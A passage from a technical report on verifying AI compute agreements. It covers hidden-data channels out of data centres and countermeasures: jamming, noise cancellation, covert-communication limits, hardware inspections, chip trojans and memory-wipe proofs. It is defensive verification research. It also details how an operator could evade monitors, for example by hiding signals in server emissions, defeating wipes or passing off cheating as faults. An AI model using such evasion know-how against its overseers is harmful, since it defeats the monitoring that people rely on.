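Training needs exact replay too, because a finished model can hide a lot of data. A 70-billion-parameter model could carry 70 gigabits if one bit were hidden in the last digit of each parameter. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose whole training run anyone can reproduce bit for bit on several kinds of processor, with a published hash for every step, but the main matrix calculations ran several times slower than usual. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced stretches of fine-tuning for models with 7 to 14 billion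 parameters, using matching GPUs and software.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a simulation in Python that handled about 39 Mb/s, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a 100 Gb/s link. They argue that the device's parts are proven, and good evidence supports this for some of them. Xing and colleagues built NetWarden on a programmable network switch, where it inspected and rewrote headers at full speed with very little delay to traffic. Passive splitters and fast hashing chips are ordinary commercial products.

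The combination is still unproven. NetWarden did not have to satisfy two parties who distrust each other, and did not force every connection into a fixed rate and order. In a busy chatbot service, connections constantly open, pause and close, so a fixed rate could waste a lot of capacity or slow the answers.

Exact replay is further along, because Cankaya tested it on real GPUs, though only with models he ran himself, not on a commercial service with constantly changing batches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one server that runs a model, one gateway built from a programmable chip and one server that checks the results, then having security specialists attack the design.

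## Can a defender jam a hidden signal and listen for it at once?

Jamming slows a hidden channel by adding noise at the operator's receiver. But the same noise also reaches the verifier's sensors and can hide the signal there, so the operator can transmit with more power without being detected. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) warn in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* that someone who jams an area to stop communication may make hidden communication easier.

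As a remedy, they suggest making noise that the defender can recognise and subtract. Military engineers use the term "look-through" for jamming that still lets the defender listen, and MIRI proposes two forms of it. In interrupted look-through, the jammer stops for brief moments while the sensor listens. In continuous look-through, the jammer never stops, and the sensor subtracts the noise. The jammer generates the noise from a secret seed, which the sensor also has but the operator does not.

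### Pausing the jammer

The pauses in jamming have to be unpredictable and too short for the sender to go quiet in time. In *A Real-Time and Protocol-Aware Reactive Jamming Framework Built on Software-Defined Radios*, Nguyen, Sahin and colleagues describe a programmable radio that responds within 80 nanoseconds of detecting a signal. If a hidden transmitter could react that fast, a sensor in a pod a few metres wide could listen usefully for roughly 100 nanoseconds per pause. A program that transmits through a server's memory would react far more slowly, if it could detect the jammer at all.

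Echoes make the pauses less useful. Suppose a radio wave crosses a metal enclosure in 10 nanoseconds and loses 1 dB each time. After 100 nanoseconds, the jamming has faded by only 10 dB. If the sender stops then, its echoes fade at the same rate as the jammer's, so the sensor never gains more than 10 dB. Panels that absorbed 10 dB per crossing would raise the gain to 100 dB.

The operator's receiver can also listen during the pauses. If the jammer is silent 1% of the time, the receiver gets up to 1% of the capacity it would have without jamming. In the earlier example of a one-milliwatt sender behind a good enclosure, that is 360 kb/s. If the receiver is in another pod that has its own jammer, the defender can prevent this by never pausing both jammers at once.

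MIRI expects pauses in the jamming to work especially well against sound, which takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 2 metres. Suppose the jammer and sensor stand together 2 metres from a sender that stops transmitting when it detects a pause. The pause takes 6 milliseconds to reach the sender, and the last of the sender's signal takes another 6 to reach the sensor. The sensor therefore has about 12 milliseconds to listen, minus the time the jammer's echoes take to fade. A hidden microphone beside the jammer, wired to the sender, would cut the 12 milliseconds to about 6.

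Pausing the jammer to listen works poorly on power cables. The signals that pass through a power filter may have frequencies of only a few hundred or a few thousand hertz, so the sensor would have to listen for milliseconds, which gives hidden electronics plenty of time to react. MIRI instead proposes continuous look-through for the cables, which means listening while the jammer keeps running.

### Subtracting the noise

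MIRI reports that ordinary radios have reduced known noise by 39 dB by subtracting it, leaving about 1/8,000 of its power. This matches the result of an experiment by Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues (2023) in *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming*. They placed three off-the-shelf radios about half a metre apart in a chamber with echo-absorbing walls. One radio sent data packets, another broadcast random noise 4 MHz wide at around 2.45 GHz, and the third recorded both.

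The noise was known in advance, but the receiver could not simply subtract it because the path through the air changed it and the two radios' clocks ran at slightly different speeds. The software estimated these effects and updated its estimates after every sample. In one example, the data signal was 28 dB weaker than the interference before subtraction and 11 dB stronger afterwards. Without jamming, it would have been 16 dB above the background noise. Subtraction weakened the interference by at most 39 dB because the radios' electronics distorted the noise in ways the software did not model.

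In a follow-up, *Wideband Cooperative Jamming with Band-Limited Known-Interference Cancellation*, Pärlin, Le Nir and colleagues (2025) generated noise 12 MHz wide from a secret seed and reduced it by about 48 dB at the receiver. They connected the radios by cable, so this test had no room echoes either. The receiver could subtract the noise even when it picked up only a 300 kHz slice, so a cheap, narrow receiver could search a wide band piece by piece. It needed tens of milliseconds to lock on, and the subtraction became much worse when strong noise overloaded the receiver.

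In a data centre, the defender could run the jammer and the sensor from one clock and give the sensor a copy of the jammer's output, including its distortion. *Full Duplex Operation for Electronic Protection* (2020) reports that a prototype radio suppressed its own transmission by 90 to 110 dB while listening. MIRI's layout, with the antenna behind a directional jammer and a metal plate between them, should also help. But the defender would have to cover 1 GHz or more instead of 4 or 12 MHz, in an enclosure full of echoes that change as fans turn and doors open.

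### What 39 dB would achieve

Suppose that the sensor and the operator's receiver pick up the hidden signal equally well, and the jamming equally well too. The sensor subtracts 39 dB of the noise and notices any signal as strong as what remains. The sender can then transmit just below that level, and its signal reaches the receiver 39 dB below the full noise. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, the capacity over 1 GHz is

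*C* = 10⁹ × log₂(1 + 10^−3.9) ≈ 180 kb/s

The defender needs about 23 dB more to reduce this to 1 kb/s, or about 16 dB more to meet MIRI's cap of 5 kb/s. With 48 dB of subtraction, the rate would be 23 kb/s, and meeting the cap would require another 7 dB.

If two pods each have their own jammer, a metal wall between them can provide the difference. Jamming a receiver in the corridor would again require a jammer outside the enclosure.

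The same subtraction would work far better on narrower channels. The table uses the frequency range of Jiang and Wright's ultrasonic links and the 10 kHz power-cable passband from earlier sections.

| Channel | Bandwidth | Capacity at −39 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 GHz | 180 kb/s |
| Ultrasound in air | 345 kHz | 63 b/s |
| One power cable | 10 kHz | 1.8 b/s |
| 64 power cables | 10 kHz each | 116 b/s |

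For sound and power cables, 39 dB would therefore be more than enough. But MIRI cites no test of noise subtraction on either, and moving air would make sound harder to predict.

### Listening for longer

A sensor can find a signal weaker than the noise by averaging the power it receives, because the signal adds to the total. The average power of *n* noise samples typically differs from the true noise power by a fraction √(2/*n*). A sensor covering 1 GHz collects 2 billion samples a second, so after 4 milliseconds the typical error is 0.05%. A signal 23 dB below the remaining noise raises the total by 0.5%, ten times that error. In principle, 4 milliseconds of listening could make up the missing 23 dB.

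A receiver with a 4 MHz bandwidth would need one second for each slice of the spectrum, or about four minutes to scan the whole gigahertz. Each further 5 dB of sensitivity would make the scan take ten times as long.

Astronomers search for faint gravitational waves by multiplying the outputs of two detectors and averaging the result, as *Searches for stochastic gravitational-wave backgrounds* (2019) explains. Each detector's own noise is independent of the other's and averages out, while a signal common to both remains. A defender could do the same with two sensors while the jammer is silent. It would work less well on the noise left after subtracting the jamming signal, since some of that noise would be common to both sensors.

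Averaging gives a precise measurement of the total power, but the defender also has to know what the power would be without the signal. If the noise level is uncertain by 0.5%, a rise of 0.5% proves nothing, however long the sensor listens. In 2008, Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai named this limit the SNR wall. If the true noise power may be up to ρ times higher or lower than expected, a power meter cannot reliably detect a signal with an SNR below

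ρ − 1/ρ

| Uncertainty about the noise power | Weakest signal a power meter can find |
|---|---|
| ±1 dB | 3.3 dB below the noise |
| ±0.1 dB | 13.4 dB below the noise |
| ±0.01 dB | 23.4 dB below the noise |

To gain 23 dB by averaging, the defender would have to know the remaining noise to within about 0.01 dB, or 0.2%. To gain the 16 dB needed for the 5 kb/s cap, they would have to know it to within about 0.06 dB, or 1.4%. Both would be difficult in a machine room where the temperature and echoes keep changing. More sophisticated detectors may have the same problem. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (2016) finds similar walls for detectors that look for correlations between samples, because the noise may be correlated too.

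### The square-root law

If the noise power is constant and the defender knows it exactly, there is no SNR wall, meaning no signal-to-noise ratio below which detection fails however long the defender listens. The square-root law of Bash and colleagues then limits how much a sender can transmit without detection.

The longer the defender listens, the smaller the change in power it can notice, so the sender has to use less power per pulse. Over *n* pulses, the safe power shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. At such low power, each pulse carries data in proportion to its power, so the total grows only as *n* × 1/√*n*, or √*n*. From their proof, the number of bits is roughly

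2ε√*n* × *N*ₛ/*N*ᵣ

when the signal reaches both sides equally well. *N*ₛ is the noise at the defender's sensor after subtraction, and *N*ᵣ is the noise at the operator's receiver. The sender chooses ε, the advantage over blind guessing that it is willing to give the defender. If ε is 0.1, the defender's rates of false alarms and missed signals add up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for guessing.

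In one day, a 1 GHz channel has room for about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ pulses. If the sensor is as noisy as the receiver, the sender can transmit about 2.6 million bits that day, an average of 30 b/s. If the sensor can subtract 39 dB of the noise, the total falls to about 330 bits, slightly more than one encryption key. Over a year, that total would be about 6,300 bits.

This is far below the 180 kb/s in the earlier example, where the sensor could detect only signals at least as strong as the remaining noise. Almost all of the difference comes from perfect calibration and a day of averaging over the whole gigahertz. The sender and receiver also need to share a secret in advance, which is easy for an operator that controls both. The defender needs only a power meter to enforce the limit.

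### How uncertainty breaks the law

A sender can hide much more data if the noise level varies. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that random changes in noise power, even within known limits, let the sender transmit hidden data at a steady rate, because the defender has no constant baseline for comparison. In *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), Biao He, Shihao Yan and colleagues object that earlier work on this effect assumed the noise level that was worst for the defender, and so could not guarantee how well the sender was hidden.

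A defender can sometimes restore the square-root limit by measuring the noise during quiet periods. Sobers and colleagues therefore studied a jammer that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next, so that the defender can't learn about one slot by measuring another. They proved that a sender can then transmit at constant power without being detected, even by the best possible detector, so the amount of hidden data grows in proportion to time. This works even though the jammer doesn't know when the sender is transmitting. A jammer that cooperates makes hiding easier, because it can turn its noise down whenever the sender transmits and keep the total power constant.

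### Which case fits a data centre?

The verifier's own jammer doesn't have to break the square-root law, because it can run at constant power and the sensor can subtract its noise. The seed used to generate the noise has to stay secret from the operator, whose receiver could otherwise subtract the noise too. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) also considers a sender that knows the jammer's noise in advance and uses it to hide.

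The servers are a bigger problem. They emit radio noise that changes with their workload, which the operator controls, so they can serve as the cooperating jammer. The operator could reduce ordinary memory traffic whenever a hidden transmitter is on, or put the message in the memory traffic itself. In either case, a sensor that measured total power might detect nothing unusual.

The square-root law is therefore a reasonable guide only at frequencies where honest servers emit little. At the frequencies of memory clocks and voltage regulators, the defender has to assume that all normal emissions might carry data, and jam at much higher power than those emissions. MIRI proposes jammers orders of magnitude stronger than the usual noise from a rack. Extra antennas would also help, since a hidden transmitter may not be in the same place as the memory chips. *Wireless Covert Communications Aided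 by Distributed Cooperative Jamming over Slow Fading Channels* (2021) cites a finding that even a few more antennas on the defender's side sharply reduce the hidden data rate.

On a power cable, honest changes in load can hide a sender's signal in the same way. If the pod's GPUs switched between high and low power together, each cable might carry a signal of about a quarter of an ampere, by the rough estimate in the section on power. Limiting 64 such cables to 5 kb/s in total would require noise on each cable 23 dB stronger than the signal, or nearly 4 amperes. Currents this large would need substantial equipment, although MIRI describes noise injection as cheap. Smoothing the load with energy storage first would reduce the noise required.

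### Could the jammer disturb the servers?

Suppose sensors can limit any sender to a microwatt, and the receiver is equally far from the sender and the jammer. The jammer then has to transmit about 0.3 watts to keep a 1 GHz-wide channel below 5 kb/s. This produces a field of about 3 volts per metre at a distance of 1 metre, a level at which manufacturers commonly test whether computer equipment withstands interference. Echoes in a metal enclosure could make the field stronger.

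MIRI expects the jamming won't harm the electronics but cites no test on AI servers. Wireless devices inside the enclosure, including maintenance staff's radios, would probably stop working.

### Failures and false alarms

If the jammer fails, a sender could use the channel's full capacity. At the 36 Mb/s of the earlier example, that could leak 16 gigabytes in an hour. The sensor would detect the failure at once, because the jamming noise would disappear, and it would then pick up any hidden signal more clearly. But the operator supplies the building's electricity and could stage a power cut, so the jammer and sensor need their own batteries.

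False alarms are likely to be more common than failures. If each of 347 pods runs one test a second, the data centre runs 30 million tests a day. Random noise alone would cause about nine false alarms a day if the alarm threshold were five standard deviations above the normal level. Raising the threshold to six would reduce that to about one a month but make the test slightly less sensitive. Real equipment produces more outliers than this calculation assumes.

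Cankaya points out that a technical anomaly doesn't reveal its cause. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but if the operator could dismiss every alarm as a fault, the sensors would deter nobody. He wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations that ends by attributing each alarm to error or malice.

### Can the operator trust the jammer?

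The verifier's antenna would stand close to servers that handle the operator's secrets. Under Cankaya's plan, the sensors can send the verifier only an alarm. The jammer is harder to check, because random noise looks like encrypted data to anyone without the seed. A malicious jammer could therefore pick up secrets from the servers and broadcast them to a receiver outside.

The verifier could reveal old seeds so that the operator could check the noise. But the operator might have recorded the jammed signal, and could then use the seed to subtract the noise and recover its hidden messages late. *Analog Cancellation of a Known Remote Interference* (Doty, Jackson and Goeckel) describes a receiver built for a scheme meant to resist this kind of delayed attack. The receiver subtracts 40 to 50 dB of known noise before it digitises the signal. An eavesdropper without the seed has to digitise the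 strong noise as well, which can permanently lose the fine detail of a weak signal. That protection would be weaker against an operator with a high-quality recorder.

### Legal limits

Jamming is illegal for most people in many countries. The US Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, and the Federal Communications Commission applies the ban to jammers even on private property. Federal agencies can use jammers under separate rules. The International Telecommunication Union's constitution requires member states to avoid harmful interference with one another's radio services, but leaves them largely free to run military radio installations as they choose.

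MIRI does not examine the law, but suggests that containing the noise in an enclosure might help. Governments could also write an exemption into an agreement. A company trying the system before any agreement would need a shielded test chamber or its regulator's permission.

### Tests so far

No published test appears to have used look-through jamming around AI servers, and in May 2026 MIRI still described a prototype as something for the parties to build. The closest experiments come from military radio research. *Simultaneous Jamming and RC System Detection* (Saikanmaki, Turunen and colleagues, 2019) studies a radio that jams an opponent's remote-control system while monitoring its transmissions. *Self interference Cancelation Performance in Full Duplex Jamming and Spectrum Monitoring* considers a similar device that jams several transmitters while detecting them.

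A useful prototype would run in a metal enclosure with a working AI rack. The experimenters would need to measure how much noise the sensor can subtract across the whole band and how far the remaining noise drifts over days of changing workloads. If the remaining noise drifts by more than about 0.06 dB, a power meter that can subtract only 39 dB could not enforce the 5 kb/s cap by averaging alone.

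## What can inspections and guards catch?

Inspectors and guards have to find hidden transmitters that are not sending, which sensors cannot detect, and stop people from carrying data out on memory sticks, which jammers cannot prevent. They can examine only a small part of a data centre's hardware, so their value depends largely on how much the operator fears exposure.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have long studied how people who distrust each other can carry out a joint calculation. They usually planned for participants who follow the rules but snoop, or for participants who will do anything. Protection against snooping alone is weak, and full protection is slow. In 2007, *Security Against Covert Adversaries* defined an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell, who wrote the paper, thought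 this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition guarantees a minimum chance of detecting cheating, but not that cheating will be prevented. The minimum is set by ε, which they call the deterrence factor. If an adversary's plan would cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. One of their protocols works like a random inspection. One side prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens nine at random to check them and uses the tenth. Someone who falsifies a single copy has a 1-in-10 chance that it stays closed and escapes detection, so ε is 9/10.

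Cankaya's rule accounts for what a cheater stands to gain or lose, which the definition omits. It requires the chance of detection *P* times the cost of exposure *C* to exceed the gain *G*. If the operator would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough.

### Does this favour the defender?

In ordinary computer security, the attacker can try again after every failure, and the defender loses after one mistake. This is reversed when the attacker must stay covert, because a single detection ends the attempt. The defender can also keep adding layers. If five independent layers each have a 30% chance of catching an attempt, together they have an 83% chance. MIRI concludes that the defender can have the advantage in a guarded building.

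The layers may not be independent, however, because an operator can build a replica of the whole installation, test its methods there, and discard any that set off an alarm. A layer that looked 30% effective may then catch none of the methods that remain.

The verifier therefore needs some defences that the operator can't copy. MIRI suggests telling the operator that the sensors can detect a signal of a certain strength, without revealing the weakest signal they can detect. That would be hard to keep secret under Cankaya's plan, in which both sides check that the sensors behave as specified, since an operator that can test a sensor can probably measure its sensitivity. Random inspections are harder to prepare for, as are later checks of stored traffic records. Cankaya wants auditors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, which the operator can't test its methods against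 in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

Deterrence can also fail because the operator is willing to accept exposure. In the longer journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell (2010) remark that people have less reason not to rob a bank if they can keep the money when caught. Cankaya's rule covers this bad case, in which the cheater keeps its gain. If detection also cancels the gain, the condition becomes

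*P* × *C* > (1 − *P*) × *G*

If exposure would hurt a cheater half as much as cheating would help, a detection chance above two-thirds deters a cheater who would lose the gain when caught, but even certain detection does not deter one who would keep it. A verifier can't take back a weapons design, for example, once it has left the building. *C* may also be low for a state that plans to leave the agreement soon or expects the other members to respond slowly. Better inspections would not help much with such a state unless they caught the cheating early enough to stop it.

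### What each kind of inspection can find

MIRI describes several levels of inspection. The more thorough ones cost more and disrupt more work.

| Inspection | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement from outside | Leaky enclosures, weak filters, broken seals | A hidden device that is switched off |
| Opening a server | Undeclared drives, antennas, loose fibre | A device inside a normal-looking part |
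| X-ray comparison with a reference part | Extra components or wiring inside a closed part | Most changes within a chip, and any change that the reference shares |
| Destructive teardown | Nearly any added device in that unit | Some changes within a chip, and everything in the units left alone |

An inspector can test an enclosure from outside by switching on a jammer inside it and measuring how much of its signal escapes. MIRI thinks inspectors could do such checks on most of a site's pods.

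Opening a server interrupts its work but exposes any undeclared hardware. MIRI considers ultrasonic transducers easy to spot, because they have no legitimate use in a server and must be exposed to the air to send sound through it. A transducer that sends sound through the rack's metal doesn't need this exposure, so an operator could hide it more easily.

X-rays can show what is inside a part without destroying it. Electronics companies already use them to find counterfeits by comparing a suspect part with a known good one, and MIRI notes that the SL5 security standard for AI requires X-ray, material and electrical tests. However, a known good part is hard to find. In a talk on sabotaged chips, Becker (2013) wrote "How to get it?" beside the reference chip in his diagram. If the operator's supplier made the reference with the same alteration, the two images will match.

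X-rays also can't reveal a change in software. Many server power supplies contain a programmable controller, and new instructions for it might turn the supply's switching circuit into a transmitter without any change to the hardware. To detect this, an inspector would have to read out the controller's program or test how the supply behaves.

In a destructive teardown, inspectors take hardware away and pull it apart with almost no time limit. MIRI is not sure whether this would give the defender the advantage against a state that can sabotage its own supply chain. Cankaya says his intuition is that it would help the defender a lot, partly because the operator would have to guess what a foreign intelligence service might notice. The operator would also want to remove or erase a server's memory before inspectors took it, because the memory could contain the operator's model weights.

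### Changes inside a chip

Alterations made during chip manufacturing are the hardest to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test on four chips with features of 28 to 90 nanometres. The researchers ground and etched the chips, took thousands of electron microscope images, and used software to compare them with the design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files. The software found 37 of them and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits.

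It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. The researchers considered this rate, one in 3,000, very good. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

Sharper images would solve only part of the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reused the same images and averaged many copies of each cell to remove the noise. On all four chips, they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, from the back of the chip. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. By swapping only such cells, they designed, but did not manufacture, a back door that let ordinary programs bypass a small processor's privilege checks.

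The researchers found the most lookalike cells on the 28-nanometre chip and expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. AI accelerators have much smaller features than that chip. Some electron microscope methods can distinguish more of these cells, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive. Non-destructive X-ray imaging at a fine enough resolution currently needs a particle accelerator.

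A chip's designer can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells. Leaving out nine cell types on the 28-nanometre chip increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. But this defence fails if the designer is dishonest or the saboteur can do more than swap cells. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom. Under an AI agreement, the operator's own country might control both the designer and the factory.

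A saboteur can also alter only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a factory that uses a separate mask for a few chips in a batch of 100, so destroying several chips to inspect them and finding them good does not prove that the rest are good.

A sabotaged accelerator still has to get its data past the taps, shielding, filters and jamming, so chip-level sabotage matters more in the verifier's and operator's own monitoring equipment than in the accelerator. Cankaya's plan treats any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically.

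### How many units to open

The formula for random checks of records also gives the chance that *n* inspections include at least one altered unit, if a fraction *p* are altered:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). The last column uses MIRI's price of $4 million a rack and assumes that inspection destroys the rack.

| Share of racks altered | Racks to inspect for a 95% chance | Value of those racks |
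|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $116 million |
| 5% | 59 | $236 million |
| 1% | 299 | $1.2 billion |

MIRI considers a sample of ten racks, which would put $40 million of hardware at risk. If the operator had altered 10% of its racks, the sample would include at least one altered rack only 65% of the time. With 1% altered, the chance falls to about 10%. A site with 347 pods has 2,776 racks, and if the operator had altered only one, a sample of ten would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

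Repeating the inspection makes it more likely to include an altered rack. Four rounds a year of ten racks each would have a 99% chance of including at least one if 10% of racks were altered, and a 33% chance if 1% were.

All these figures assume that an inspector who opens an altered unit always recognises the alteration. If inspectors recognise it only a fraction *d* of the time, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*. With 5% of racks altered, the verifier then needs 119 samples instead of 59 if *d* is one half, and 598 if *d* is one tenth. Inspectors' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A device that fools one inspector will probably fool the next, and the operator can test the device on its own experts beforehand. If nobody can recognise the device, a larger sample destroys more hardware without improving the chance of detection.

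The verifier can save money by destroying only the parts most likely to hide something. Suppose 10% of racks each contain one altered power supply among 50. Then 0.2% of the supplies are altered, and the verifier has to take apart 1,497 of them for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If each supply cost $1,000, this would cost $1.5 million, compared with $116 million for 29 whole racks. But the verifier has to guess the right kind of part.

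Sensor readings can improve the odds by showing inspectors where to look. Speed also matters, because an operator with a day's warning could replace the chosen unit. Cankaya suggests designing the optical parts that both sides rely on so that staff can swap them while the system runs, allowing either side to send one to a laboratory immediately.

### Guards, seals and memory sticks

A one-terabyte memory card is about the size of a fingernail. A hidden channel at 5 kb/s would take 51 years to carry that much data. One person who gets such a card past the guards, on the way in or out, can therefore negate the protection of every filter and jammer.

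Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and of every device they touch inside. He would also monitor the cables of the verifier's equipment and the area around the building. MIRI suggests multinational guards, tamper-evident cameras, motion sensors and inspection teams whose members watch one another. The operator also has reason to want mixed teams, because an inspector could be a spy.

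A large data centre can't stay locked, because technicians have to go in to repair hardware. A site with 200,000 GPUs can expect about 96 hardware failures a day. If one in ten needed a visit, technicians would go in about ten times a day with tools and spare parts. Broken drives are a particular risk, because the operator has a good excuse for sending them back to the manufacturer. The guards could require staff to shred the drives on site, and could issue memory sticks that never leave the building.

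Seals help keep an inspection's findings valid after the inspectors leave. Without them, the operator could put a transmitter back into a server the day after inspectors had cleared it. MIRI proposes casting some of the verifier's devices in transparent resin full of reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, which the verifier photographs and compares at later visits. Anyone who cut into the resin would have to reproduce the pattern exactly to hide the cut. The pattern can't reveal anything that went wrong before the resin set, such as sabotage at the factory.

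Cankaya doubts that any seal will be fully reliable against a capable state in the near future. He would use seals alongside guards and cameras.

### Wiping the memory

A secret job can produce results much faster than a 5 kb/s channel can send them, so the operator could store the results and send them slowly over months. To prevent this, the verifier can periodically make the operator overwrite all the memory in a pod. With weekly wipes, the channel could send at most about 380 megabytes before the rest was erased. A 70-billion-parameter model would take 3.5 years to send, so it could not be sent in full between wipes.

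The operator might get around wiping by running exactly the same job again after each wipe and sending the next part of the answer, but that would multiply the computing it had to hide. Wiping does little against short answers, which take only seconds to send.

The operator's machines could report a deletion that never happened, so the verifier can't rely on asking the operator to delete its files. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains that the operator has to fill the memory with numbers that look random instead. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a time limit for each reply. If the operator had kept something else in those locations, it would not have the right numbers.

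Sending the numbers to a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would take two to three hours over a 400 Gb/s link. Sending a short seed from which the machine calculates the numbers is faster, but a cheating machine could then keep its secret data and calculate each number only when the verifier asked for it.

To stop this, the method calculates each number by hashing several earlier ones. The machine discards the numbers that would be easy to recalculate and stores only those that need a long chain of hashes. In the tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within the time limit of 1 millisecond, while recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536. A hidden chip that hashed 60% faster than the processor could therefore beat the test. A shorter time limit would require an even faster chip, and Amodo Design considers 1 millisecond a cautious overestimate of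 the delay on a data centre's network.

In the first experiments, the program wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and all of an attached drive. Amodo Design then used speed tests on a server with H200 GPUs to estimate that wiping the working memory of one GB200 server, the type in NVIDIA's recent racks, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of storage as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to 160 megabytes a second after a fast start.

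A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of a server's time if it lasted 43 minutes and 14% if it lasted 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once should shorten the wipe. A data centre could also move the drives out of the servers so the verifier could deal with them separately.

The whole pod must be tested at the same time, or the operator could move its data from one machine to another before the wipe. The time limit does not prevent this because, according to Cankaya, a server can fetch data from another server's memory in 1 to 2 microseconds, hundreds of times faster than the limit, and nobody has shown that a network probe can tell the two servers' memories apart. A computer outside the perimeter would be much less useful to the operator, because a 5 kb/s channel needs about 51 milliseconds to deliver one 32-byte number. The cap on leakage therefore makes the wipe more trustworthy.

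Some memory always stays unwiped because the machine needs working software during the test. Amodo Design expects to get this part below 1 gibibyte. That is too small for a large model but could hold about 500 million tokens of text at 16 bits each, or many of the small add-ons that give an approved model new skills. Network switches and the spare capacity inside drives can also store data. The verifier can only test memory that it knows about, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared drives.

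### Cheating or malfunction?

An operator that sets off an alarm can blame a fault. Aumann and Lindell addressed the same weakness in protocols by requiring that a protocol accuse only parties that had cheated. Otherwise, anyone caught could blame the protocol. They gave little weight to the excuse that a computer had crashed, because a participant can save every step to disk and resume, so an irreversible crash at the critical moment would look very suspicious.

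Hardware faults give an operator a more plausible excuse for an alarm. If genuine faults cause about 100 unexplained alarms a year, that number will vary by about ten through chance alone, so five extra alarms from cheating would not stand out. Cankaya wants engineers to test the system before anyone relies on it, so that both sides know which false alarms are normal and what causes them, but the operator would also learn from those tests which faults to imitate.

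Physical evidence is harder to explain away than a sensor reading. A burst of radio noise might come from a loose cable, but an ultrasonic transducer glued inside a rack has no innocent purpose. It makes sense to follow a suspicious reading with an inspection, and to make an accusation only after the inspectors have found something. Software that makes ordinary servers transmit leaves no such object, so the verifier may have only a pattern of readings.

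Cankaya cites the overconfident judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating in response to ambiguous technical signs. Arms control has also produced ways to inspect secret objects. CIVET, a system for checking nuclear warheads, analyses radiation readings on simple hardware with software that both sides developed, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. A similar device might compare a server part with a reference without revealing the design. But if the part failed the check, the inspectors would not know why, and the two sides would have to agree on how much more the operator must disclose.

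The verifier may also have to convince other countries that cheating took place. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party that detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. The paper proposes protocols that produce a certificate of the cheating, which the honest party can publish. Finding a hidden transmitter produces no such certificate, so the operator could say that the inspectors planted it. Both sides could reduce that risk by opening the server together on camera, putting both their seals on the suspect part, and sending it to a laboratory in a third country.

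## What would a protected data centre look like, and what would it cost?

MIRI has published a design for retrofitting an eight-rack pod with metal walls, power filters, jammers and sensors. MIRI estimates the parts would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks. That figure leaves out guards, inspections and server downtime, which together would probably cost far more than the parts. No test of the complete design appears to have been published.

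### Rack, pod or building?

The verifier first has to decide what to put inside each perimeter. MIRI's outermost perimeter is the data centre, and smaller ones around pods or racks can sit inside it. Smaller perimeters leave fewer GPUs free to work together unmonitored, but they require more walls, taps and inspections. The table compares the options for a site with 200,000 GPUs.

| | Around each rack | Around each pod | Around the building |
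|---|---|---|---|
| Number of perimeters | 2,776 | 347 | 1 |
| GPUs that can communicate freely inside | 72 | 576 | 200,000 |
| Power cables to protect | 22,208 | 22,208 | About 100 large feeds |
| Total leak at 5 kb/s per perimeter | 13.9 Mb/s | 1.7 Mb/s | 5 kb/s |

The number of building feeds is based on an assumed draw of one megawatt per pod. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, describes filters of up to 4,800 amperes for a building's main supply. At 400 volts, a three-phase feed of that size carries about 3.3 megawatts.

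Each power cable serves a single rack, so moving the perimeter from the pod to the rack adds no cables. But if each rack is allowed to leak as much as a pod, the site could leak eight times as much in total. To keep the total the same, the verifier would have to limit each rack to 625 b/s.

A perimeter around the whole building has the fewest cables and the simplest taps, but an operator could use all 200,000 GPUs inside it for one secret job. A cap of 5 kb/s for the whole building would also be much harder to enforce, because it allows each pod an average of only 14 b/s.

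A perimeter around each pod works well for serving users, because the heavy traffic between accelerators stays inside. MIRI expects only a few gigabits per second of users' traffic to cross the boundary. But operators often use separate servers to read the user's prompt and to write the answer, and the reading servers send the writing servers a large set of intermediate results called the KV cache. If these servers are in different pods, the smallest self-contained unit is a pair of pods. MIRI thinks the unit could be smaller, since each pod usually holds several groups of servers for each job.

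A large training run is spread over many pods. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the pods have to exchange more than a terabit per step, and a verifier can't block that traffic without stopping the run. It can either put all the pods inside one perimeter or monitor the links between them.

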